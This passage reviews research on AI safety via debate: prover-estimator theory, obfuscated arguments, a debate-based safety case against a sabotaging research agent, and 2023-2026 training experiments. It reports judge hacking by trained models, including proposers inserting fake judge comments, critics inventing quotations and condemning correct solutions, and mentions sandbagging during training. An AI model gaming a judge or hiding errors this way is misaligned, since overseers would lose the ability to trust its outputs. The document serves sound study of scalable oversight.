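In 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving avoided this by requiring the conclusion to be more certain than the subclaims. For instance, if the estimator gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true, it should give the conclusion something like 95%. This works when the subclaims are separate pieces of evidence and the conclusion holds as long as enough of them do. But it depends on how the possible errors are related. An estimator could assign a 10% chance to all the evidence being wrong together, in which case the conclusion is 90% likely to be right, no more than each piece of evidence.

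The definition in the July 2026 version covers every way the errors could be related. It also replaces the old requirement with a number, ρ (rho). For any ε, if the estimator's error on each subclaim is at most ε, its error on the conclusion must be at most ρ × ε. Because the errors may all occur together, ρ cannot be less than 1 if the subclaims matter to the conclusion at all.

For example, suppose a debater claims that most of 12 studies support a drug, and eight do. If two of those eight were wrong, there would no longer be a majority. An estimator could pick two of the eight at random and say they are wrong. Each supporting study would then have a 25% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion would be certain to fail, so ρ is 4. With 1,200 studies, of which 800 support the drug, ρ is still 4. If the conclusion instead depends on every one of 12 steps, ρ is 12, and if it depends on every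 one of 1,200 steps, ρ is 1,200.

In the corrected theorem, the rewards depend on ρ. If the debate has d splits, an honest prover receives 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> from a truthful estimator, and no other estimator can reduce this on average. In the table, ρ is 2 and d is 1, which gives 1/4. For any prover, there is also an estimator that limits its average reward to about 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> times the share of questions it answers correctly, so the prover can increase its reward only by answering correctly more often.

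This result applies to a Stackelberg equilibrium, where the prover chooses a strategy first and the estimator responds as well as it can. In practice, developers would update the estimator several times for each update of the prover. They could also use the prover's average reward to detect problems. If an honest prover should earn 0.25 but the trained prover earns 0.10 against a strong estimator, the trained prover either often gives wrong answers or cannot find stable arguments for the right ones.

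### Making arguments stable with independent evidence

If an argument is fragile, the prover may be able to add redundancy. Brown-Cohen and Irving use the mathematician John von Neumann's method for building reliable machines from unreliable parts. For every judgement the argument needs, the prover finds many independent pieces of evidence and takes a majority vote. If each piece is right two thirds of the time, a majority of 101 is right more than 99.9% of the time. Brown-Cohen and Irving proved in 2025 that enough independent evidence makes an argument stable under the definition of stability they used at the time.

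But the evidence has to be independent. If 101 studies all used the same faulty instrument, they may be worth no more than one, and asking the judge about more of them will not reveal the shared flaw. Somebody has to understand where the evidence came from, and Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether people can tell if even three pieces are independent.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) designed protocols that use a single prover instead of two debaters. Debate relies on two equally able systems, one of which is truthful, and developers may not have such a pair. The single-prover protocols work if the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same when a small fraction of the human judgements are wrong. If any 1% of the judgements could be wrong without changing the result, the most efficient protocol needs on the order of 100 checks, however long the computation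 is.

A dishonest prover could try to change its earlier answers after learning which ones the judge will check. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues make the prover send a short digital fingerprint of its answers in advance, which serves much the same purpose as cross-examination. The fingerprint does not help with arguments that are too long to write, because the prover still has to carry out the whole computation. Fragile arguments also remain a problem. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no such method can work for every computation, since a judge may have to check every answer if the result depends on all of them. They suggest making human judgements robust by rephrasing questions or taking a majority vote among several people, which helps with careless mistakes but not with mistakes that most people make.

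### The honest arguments that are still missing

In the comments on the June 2025 post, Barnes told Pfau that the new protocol did not solve the original problem in the examples she and Christiano had published in 2020. Judges could always have ignored every argument that might be obfuscated, but they would then also have ignored honest arguments that look the same.

The honest proof in the RSA-2048 example is not stable, because a single false step would invalidate it. Barnes pointed out that the 2025 definition excluded any argument in which errors accumulate, including any proof that needs every step to be correct.

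The 2026 definition does not exclude these arguments, but they require a great deal of computation. An honest argument that splits in two ten times has 1,024 steps that all have to be true. Here ρ is 2 and d is 10, so the honest prover receives a reward of 1/2,048. It can win or lose up to 1 on the judge's check, and training would have to pick out the much smaller reward from that noise. The theorem's limit on the estimator's computation also grows with the square of 2,048, about 4.2 million. Checking all 1,024 steps would take less work. Barnes's objection predates the correction but still applies.

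Pfau thought the result should still change many researchers' minds, because it separates the two problems and solves one. He also thought models already generalise fairly well from tasks with checkable answers to questions whose answers are harder to check. On this view, debate only has to make that generalisation more reliable, and its value depends on how much the training costs.

Irving had already agreed with Barnes that the paper did not settle the practical question, and the post leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments. Irving added that stability is not enough, because the argument must also be reasonably compact and the prover must know the answer to each claim. Without that last condition, a prover could create any amount of redundant evidence by rewriting a problem in a special algebraic form, though it might not know whether the new claims were true.

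Barnes saw two ways forward. In one, obfuscated arguments turn out to be rare, either because they are hard to construct or because most true answers have compact and stable arguments. But a model that learned a foreign language only by reading texts in that language, for example, might translate it correctly without having any argument a person could follow.

The other possibility is a protocol that tests whether the debaters would notice a flaw. In the RSA-2048 example, debaters who understand mathematics could quickly tell if a lemma in the honest proof were false, but they could not tell which range contains a factor. A judge who could detect this difference could trust some long, fragile arguments, if those arguments match how the debaters understand the subject. This would save more of the honest arguments from 2020 than adding evidence would, but nobody in the discussion had such a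 protocol.

### A small attempt at training

The theorem describes what happens if training reaches an equilibrium. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to reach one with reinforcement learning. In their main experiment, the prover and the estimator were two copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, which was very small by 2026 standards. The questions came from QuALITY, the same reading test that the human debates used. Two larger models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge, checking each final claim several times and taking a majority vote.

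The estimator was trained in every round to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's verdicts. The Brier score measured its progress. This is the squared difference between a probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The prover was updated every fifth round and rewarded for finding bad estimates and reaching correct answers.

Neither model learned much. The estimator's scores kept fluctuating, and its accuracy stayed near 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. Runs with 3-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models were just as noisy. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it could read the story.

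Guan and Hou think these failures reinforced each other. Incoherent subclaims are hard to judge, so the verdicts are unreliable. An estimator that learns from unreliable verdicts remains inaccurate, and its random errors give the prover nothing consistent to exploit. This explanation is plausible, and the theorem doesn't address the problem because it assumes players that are already good at the game.

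Guan and Hou's experiment cannot support their further claim that the failure comes from a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn, and not merely from the size of the models. They list the small models, limited computing power and shallow debates among their limitations. The main experiment ran for at most 100 rounds, which gave the prover no more than 20 updates. The 8-billion-parameter model needed four days for 120 rounds. Their estimator also learned to match the judge's verdicts rather than to win the zero-sum game that the theorem describes.

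The experiment also did not test obfuscation. The debates were too short for long chains of dependent claims, and the researchers neither planted hidden errors nor measured whether the prover created any. A model that cannot split a claim into relevant parts will not be able to hide a flaw among a thousand of them. The experiment mostly shows that developers need a competent prover and estimator before training them against each other. As a next step, Guan and Hou suggest checking that a prompted model can write coherent subclaims, then training the estimator separately on a set of good ones.

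### What a safety case would need

In May 2025, a month before prover-estimator debate appeared, Buhl and colleagues had sketched how debate might support a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Irving and Pfau were among the co-authors. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage the work, for instance by reporting false results. Developers train the agent to be honest through debate and keep training it while it is in use. The argument rests on four claims:

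- The agent has become good at the debate game.
- An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
- It will not become much less honest while the company is using it.
- The company can tolerate some errors in the work.

To support the claim that the agent is good at the game, developers need to know that it did not avoid certain strategies during training. A model that deliberately never tried its best arguments could seem to have reached its limit when it had not.

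Obfuscated arguments threaten the claim that skill at debate implies honesty, because if an agent can win with an error that nobody can find, its skill is no evidence that it tells the truth. Buhl and colleagues had no protocol that ruled this out, so their sketch assumes that later research will supply one. Prover-estimator debate fills part of the gap, but only for questions with stable arguments and only if training gets close to the equilibrium. For other questions, an honest agent may have no way to earn its reward, and the company would lose the use of its correct answers.

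The theorem also gives a guarantee only on average. When its conditions hold closely enough, the prover answers correctly with a probability above 1 − 5ε, where ε is a small number that developers can reduce by using more computation. If ε is 1%, up to 500 answers in 10,000 could be wrong, and the theorem doesn't prevent those from being the most important ones. The claim about tolerating errors matters because a company can repeat an experiment after a false result, but it may not get a second chance if the false result was about whether a new system was safe.

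The judge can also make systematic errors. Charlie Steiner, another commenter on the June 2025 post, asked what would happen if people tended to believe claims that sounded positive. The prover writes the subclaims and chooses which one the judge will see, so it could steer every debate towards such a claim. Irving agreed that this was a serious problem. Debate is a quick way to find out what people would conclude if they examined everything, but people with a shared bias could still be wrong after doing so. His example, close to the one in the safety case, was that many organisations plan to use methods like debate to supervise AI systems that do safety research, and "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work."

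## Training models to win debates, 2023 to 2026

Training models on a judge's verdicts, as the 2018 proposal intended, tests the judge harder than having already trained models debate. A model rewarded whenever the judge agrees with it will learn, over thousands of debates, what makes that judge agree. If that is something other than the truth, the model learns to win by exploiting the judge's errors, which is called judge hacking.

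### Early attempts with assigned answers

In 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan at Anthropic trained versions of Claude 2 to debate in the hidden-passage setting. Neither debater saw the other's argument, because earlier models at the company had struggled to engage with an opponent. The judge, also a version of Claude 2, scored both answers, and each debater's reward was its own answer's score minus its opponent's. Radhakrishnan also trained the judge, using the correct answers.

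The debaters became more persuasive, and the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. However, the two higher figures come from earlier and later versions of the judge. When the judge was held fixed, stronger debaters had no large effect on its accuracy. The improvement therefore seems to have come from teaching the judge, which requires known answers, rather than from improving the debaters.

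Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, kept the judge fixed while the debaters improved. Their debater was a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they had first trained on human verdicts from earlier studies because the original model agreed with a lone adviser 72% of the time. The debater began by imitating transcripts of human and GPT-4 debates, then learned from debates against itself:

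1. At each turn, the model writes two versions of its speech.
2. The debate continues from each version to the end, and the judge reports its confidence in the model's answer.
3. Training makes the version that led to higher confidence more likely.

A large difference in the judge's confidence affects training more than a small one. If the judge's average confidence is r<sub>1</sub> after one speech and r<sub>2</sub> after the other, the model is trained toward a preference of 1/(1 + e<sup>−7(r<sub>1</sub> − r<sub>2</sub>)</sup>) for the first speech. For confidences of 70% and 50%, the target is about 80%. For 52% and 50%, it is about 53%, so the model learns little from a difference that may be noise.

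The debater won 31% of debates against a range of versions of itself before this training and 67% after it. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the final debater than with the initial one, a small but clearly significant gain. Arnesen and his co-authors also trained advisers that had no opponent. This training made the advisers more persuasive too, but it did not make the judge more accurate.

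During training, debaters nearly doubled the number of words they quoted from the story, while advisers quoted less and mostly repeated themselves. The debaters who did best with the training judge also did best with GPT-4o, which was not used in training. This was much less true of advisers, which suggests that they had learned the training judge's weaknesses.

Arnesen and colleagues then tried to find out which part of a debate helps the judge.

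| What the judge read | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One adviser, defending a random answer | 68% |
| An adviser for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| An adviser for each answer, read together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of the advantage came from judges hearing a case for both answers. Replying to an opponent seems to have mattered little, since judges were as accurate when each side gave one speech as when each gave two. In an earlier report on single-speech debates, NYU's Alignment Research Group had found that stronger models also made judges more accurate in comparison conditions without a real debate.

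### Measuring the proposer instead of the judge

Neither experiment could test whether debate teaches a model to choose true answers, because the researchers chose which answer it defended and, half the time, rewarded it for defending a wrong one.

The 2026 training experiments used a format like Elasky and colleagues', in which a critic examines the proposer's own answer. In some versions the proposer can reply. The proposer's reward rises with the judge's approval, and the critic's falls by the same amount. Researchers then measure how often the trained proposer's answers are correct, instead of how often the judge is right.

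This measure can improve even when the judge is often wrong. Suppose 70% of solutions are correct, and the judge approves 40% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. The judge is right only 55% of the time, but a correct solution earns four times as much reward on average as a wrong one. A second judge that approves 95% of correct solutions and 90% of wrong ones is right about 70% of the time, but gives the proposer little incentive to solve the problem properly.

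### Best-of-N selection as a cheap substitute

Training runs are expensive, and a disappointing result may be due to poor settings rather than the debate rules. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment therefore used best-of-N selection instead of training. Khan and colleagues had used this method to make debaters more persuasive. Arcadia applied it to both sides and checked whether the chosen solutions were correct.

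For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. In some debates it also wrote 20 replies to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged each debate by estimating the probability that the solution was correct. The procedure then selected critiques that lowered the judge's estimate, and solutions that kept a high estimate despite those critiques. For each question, the version with replies took about 52,500 calls to Claude and cost around $500.

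The researchers could vary the strength of selection without generating anything new. Suppose they rank N solutions from worst to best by the judge's score, and draw n of them at random, allowing repeats. The probability that the solution in position r is the best one drawn is

(r/N)<sup>n</sup> − ((r − 1)/N)<sup>n</sup>.

The first term is the chance that no solution better than r is drawn, and the second is the chance that every solution drawn is worse than r. With 50 solutions, the top one has a 2% chance of being selected with one draw and about an 18% chance with ten. Larger values of n therefore simulate a proposer that has become better at pleasing the judge.

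The main results come from 28 questions that Claude usually got wrong. They covered programming, the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, and proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Without a critic, selection raised the judge's approval of the programming solutions but lowered their accuracy, which is called judge hacking. On the puzzles, it raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

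Adding a critic reduced judge hacking on the programming questions and proofs, but selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference to accuracy. Replies helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on proofs. Giving the proposer more room to think worked less well than adding a debate on programming and puzzles, but better on proofs.

The results behind these averages varied between questions. Choosing stronger critiques did help on half of the ten programming questions, because the stronger critics were better at finding an input on which the program failed. One program was meant to calculate the average number of steps a random walk from the centre of a star-shaped network takes to visit every point. For a star with two points, the program gave 6. A weak critique also gave 6 and found no error, and the judge put the solution's chance of being right at 59%. A strong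 critique gave 4 as the correct answer, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

The program and the strong critique were both wrong. The walker needs one step to reach the first point, one to return to the centre, and an average of three more to reach the other point, for a total of 5. The judge reached the right verdict because of the critique's false calculation. The proposer would still have received the right reward, but a judge that accepts such a critique might also accept one against a correct program.

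The group calls its result on stronger critics inconclusive. It had too few questions to detect a small benefit, and the proposers may not have been under enough pressure to need a better critic. A follow-up comment on the post reports that averaging the judge's estimate over several ordinary critiques helped much more than looking for the most damaging one. Extra critiques may therefore help mainly by making a noisy judge more consistent.

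Best-of-N selection also handles each question separately and can choose only from what the model already writes. Reinforcement learning can gradually teach a model to do something it almost never did before, and to do it on every question.

### Critics that condemned every solution

An experiment published in July 2026 showed how this can go wrong. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, and the judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller and weaker model. They debated the harder problems in MATH, a well-known set of competition questions. For comparison, the researchers trained one proposer with a judge but no critic, and another with rewards based on the true answers. A debate run of 100 steps, with 512 debates per step, cost roughly $250.

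The proposers became more accurate in every run. With the weak judge, training with debate made them more accurate than training with the judge alone, but less accurate than training on true answers. When another copy of Qwen was the judge, the methods gave similar results, because that judge could recognise almost every correct solution at the start.

The critics, meanwhile, learned to call solutions incomplete, inadequate and unproven in strong, emotional language, whether or not they had found a mistake. In the longer version of the debate, where the critic spoke last, some critics first wrote that a solution appeared correct and then condemned it when the proposer could no longer reply. After about 50 training steps of this version, the weak judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mostly because it was rejecting correct solutions. The stronger judge made the same kind of error, but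 less often and later in training.

The proposers could still improve because a correct solution was presumably still somewhat more likely to win than a wrong one. But they would stop improving if the critic became so persuasive that the judge rejected every solution, since correct and wrong solutions would then earn the same reward.

The researchers blamed the rules more than the models. The critic benefited only when the judge rejected a solution, it had no reason to be honest, and it spoke last. The researchers suggested penalising the critic if the proposer can show that its criticism is baseless, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time, as in OpenAI's 2019 rules. Neither change would necessarily be enough, because critics might find another trick.

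The harsh critiques are clearly visible in the transcripts. The evidence that debate beats a judge alone is weaker, because it comes from a single random seed and the researchers put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for the judge alone.

### What happens without a critic

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a larger experiment in August. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult competition for school students. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training and could solve 66.7% of the test problems on its own. The proposer's accuracy started slightly below the judge's but soon exceeded it.

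The judge assessed each solution eight times. If six of the eight verdicts were favourable, the proposer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results, except in one run that used them as the reward.

When the judge worked without a critic, the proposer learned to insert fake comments from the judge or a critic into its solutions. It did this in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. It also skipped steps, used authoritative language and claimed that problems were flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge's approval kept rising while the proposer's accuracy fell.

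To track judge hacking, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, which compares the judge's verdicts with the truth. It is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. If TP and FP are the numbers of correct and wrong solutions that the judge approves, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and correct solutions that it rejects, then

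MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The numbers in this example are invented. The proposer gets 70 of 100 problems right in both cases, but in the second it has learned to fool the judge.

| | Before judge hacking | After judge hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions approved | 65 of 70 | 68 of 70 |
| Wrong solutions approved | 6 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Average reward | 0.71 | 0.92 |
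| MCC | 0.74 | 0.29 |

A developer without the true answers would see only the rising reward and might conclude that training was going well.

### How much debate recovered

With a critic, the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and the proposer reached a higher peak accuracy on problems outside the training set.

| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy |
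|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.63% |
| Judge with a critic | 4 | 74.74% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.30% |

Training on true answers scored 4.67 points higher than relying on the judge alone (77.30 versus 72.63). Adding a critic raised the judge-alone score by 2.11 points, to 74.74. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the points lost by relying on the judge alone.

The 45% figure is uncertain because it comes from dividing one small difference by another. The run with true answers has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, which alone could put the recovered share anywhere between about a third and two thirds. The debate figures also combine runs with different instructions and different limits on how much the critic could write. Kenton and colleagues give a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was higher than that of the judge alone, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident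 because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

The more useful result is that accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. A proposer trained by the judge alone reached 72.63% only briefly, and the researchers could identify that peak only because they had the answers. On a task without known answers, a developer would not know when to stop training, because the judge's approval keeps rising after accuracy starts to fall. A method that stays near its best accuracy is therefore more useful than one with a slightly higher peak that nobody can identify.

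The experiment also tested whether self-play would cycle between honesty and lying, a worry raised in 2018. Kenton and colleagues paired proposers and critics from different stages of training. Both sides improved early on, and their results were fairly stable after about 40% of the training, with no clear sign of cycling. Kenton and colleagues do not know why the proposer stopped improving before it reached the accuracy of the run with true answers.

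### Limiting what the critic can write

Debate worked only after the researchers limited the length of critiques. In preliminary runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer, the critic won almost every debate, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The judge was treating length as a sign of quality. The main runs limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward for going over. The critic's private reasoning still had no length limit.

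These limits prevented the collapse, but they did not make the critic honest. It learned to point out real gaps in solutions but also to complain about trivial ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. In a plain-language account of the work, the researchers describe the critic using bold type and capital letters to insist that a solution contained a catastrophic flaw. They think debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players.

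They can tolerate some of this because they discard the critic after training. They compare it to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest case for a client, guilty or not. By this standard, a critic may lie as long as the proposer learns to give correct answers. The comparison works only if the judge can see through most of the lies, because if false critiques are as persuasive as true ones, the proposer gets no more reward for correct answers than for wrong ones.

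A short critique also leaves less room for explanation. A hundred words may be enough to point out a wrong calculation, but not to explain a subtle gap to a judge that could not have solved the problem. The limit protects the judge from empty persuasion, but it also excludes some evidence the judge may need.

### A weaker judge and an extra reply

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words. The critics began making bolder false claims, such as inventing quotations from solutions and saying that the proposer had misread the question, and the judge often accepted these claims.

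The judge stayed most reliable when it saw a solution, a critique and the proposer's reply, less reliable without the reply, and least reliable with only the solution. With the reply, proposers trained by the weakened judge were nearly as accurate as those trained by the normal judge with a critic alone. The reply made no difference for the normal judge.

This helps explain why extra rounds added so little in earlier studies of finished models. A judge may not need a reply to a critique it can check itself, but it does need one when it believes invented quotations, which training makes more common. However, the proposers used their replies partly to shout back in capital letters and accuse the critic, so the improvement does not mean the exchanges became more thoughtful.

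### Knowing the truth and getting it across

The main experiment rewarded the critic for getting solutions rejected, even correct ones. To see what critics could learn with a stronger incentive to be honest, Kenton and colleagues kept the proposer fixed and trained the critic with the true answers.

One critic was rewarded for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this reasonably well. Another was rewarded when the judge reached the right verdict, so it had to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones. The second critic improved only slowly, possibly because the judge was too unpredictable to learn from or changed its verdict too rarely.

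Elasky and colleagues had found that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at recognising correct solutions. The slow progress here suggests that a critic with that ability can still struggle to help the judge recognise them. Training the critic harder would not necessarily help, because becoming more intimidating may be an easier way for it to earn more reward.

Instructions had much less influence than rewards. In most runs, the researchers told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training, but by the end it rarely did, and it behaved the same way as a critic told to attack.

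The same thing happened in the other direction when the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers. At first it obeyed, and sometimes revealed the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training then taught it to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, because correct solutions won more often. This is encouraging, but the researchers call it a relatively mild test. A model with a harmful goal from earlier training might behave differently from one that has just received a strange instruction.

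### Does the critic have to learn?

Arcadia Alignment found that an ordinary critic did about as well as one selected for damaging critiques. But in preliminary runs at Google DeepMind, using a fixed critic worked no better than using the judge alone. Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic must train alongside the proposer.

Both results could be right. Ten draws from a pool of solutions may not be enough to find a way to fool a fixed critic, while a model in a long training run can find one and use it on every problem. Kenton and colleagues also found that judge hacking transferred to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be similar across problems, while each problem needs its own mathematics. But the fixed critics were a side experiment, for which they give no figures. A full comparison of fixed and trained critics under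 the same conditions would show whether debate needs two learning opponents.

Debate training is also less efficient than using the judge alone. To keep it stable, the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value. Only about half of each batch trained the proposer, and accuracy took longer to reach its peak. The two roles may also have interfered with each other because they shared one model. Separate models would avoid this but need twice the memory.

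Simpler remedies did worse. When the judge chose the better of two solutions, the proposer learned to hack the judge faster. When the proposer had to write short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

### Why the July and August results differ

In both experiments, proposers improved and critics learned to manipulate the judge. The judge became much less accurate in the July experiment but stayed reliable for most of training in the August one. The set-ups differed in several ways that could explain the difference.

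| | July | August |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Harder questions from MATH | Harder, similar to the AIME competition |
| Debaters | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Gemini 2.5 Flash class |
| Main judge | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Limit on each critique | 768 tokens, or several hundred words | 50 to 150 words |
| Last speaker | Critic | Critic, or proposer when there was a reply |

Kenton and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of the problems. Qwen could already solve most of the July questions, and they think the July team restricted the model's reasoning to leave room for improvement. If the proposer is usually right, an honest critic has few errors to find, and the easiest way for it to increase its reward is to attack correct solutions. In August, both debaters still had a lot of mathematics to learn.

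The judge and the word limits probably mattered too. The August critics also dominated when they could write freely and bluffed more when the judge was weaker, the same conditions in which the July critics did the most damage. But nobody has varied these factors separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed. If the judge is the main factor, debate training will work best where supervision is already fairly good, and less well where people most need help.

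### More judges, or different ones

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues tested weaker models as judges of debates about science and technology. The debaters had no debate training, so they had not learned any judge's weaknesses. Debate raised the accuracy of one judge, GPT-5.2, from 84.9% to 90.4%. It lowered the accuracy of another, Claude Sonnet 4, from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this fall could be due to chance. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model that answers questions well will also judge debates well, even before debaters are trained against it.

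Some researchers have suggested using a panel of judges, because a trick that fools one judge may not fool them all. Carro and colleagues found that larger panels did not make model judges more accurate. When seven copies of one model discussed their verdicts, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models playing people with different backgrounds, minority judges gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. A mixed panel might therefore be harder for debaters to exploit, but Carro and colleagues did not train debaters against one.

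Returning to human judges would not remove the problem. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that manipulative rhetoric moved people's verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using it.

### Tasks with answers that someone can check

All the 2026 experiments with proposers and critics used mathematics, programming or puzzles, so that researchers could check the proposer's answers. Developers need debate for tasks without an answer key, such as open-ended research or summarising very long documents, because where true answers exist they can use those as the reward. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find tasks without an answer key harder, since vague questions make it more difficult to tell a sound argument from a plausible one. They suggest testing debate on these tasks with a stronger model in place of the answer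 key, though that model would also make mistakes.

Even in mathematics, the August experiment scored only the final answer, so a proposer could reach the correct answer by faulty reasoning and still receive full marks. This also made judging harder, because when a critic showed that a step was wrong, the judge still had to work out whether the final answer was right. In the 2018 proposal, the debate would have narrowed to the faulty step and ended there.

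Judge hacking also differs from the problem of obfuscated arguments. When a critic wins by inventing a quotation, a more careful judge could catch it by comparing the quotation with the solution. Careful checking is not enough against an obfuscated argument, because nobody can tell the judge which step to check. Better judges, word limits and mixed panels could all reduce judge hacking without solving the problem of obfuscated arguments.

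The mathematics problems were unlikely to bring out obfuscated arguments, because their solutions are short and a critic can often find a mistake by redoing a calculation. Guan and Hou's small training runs did not test for such arguments either.
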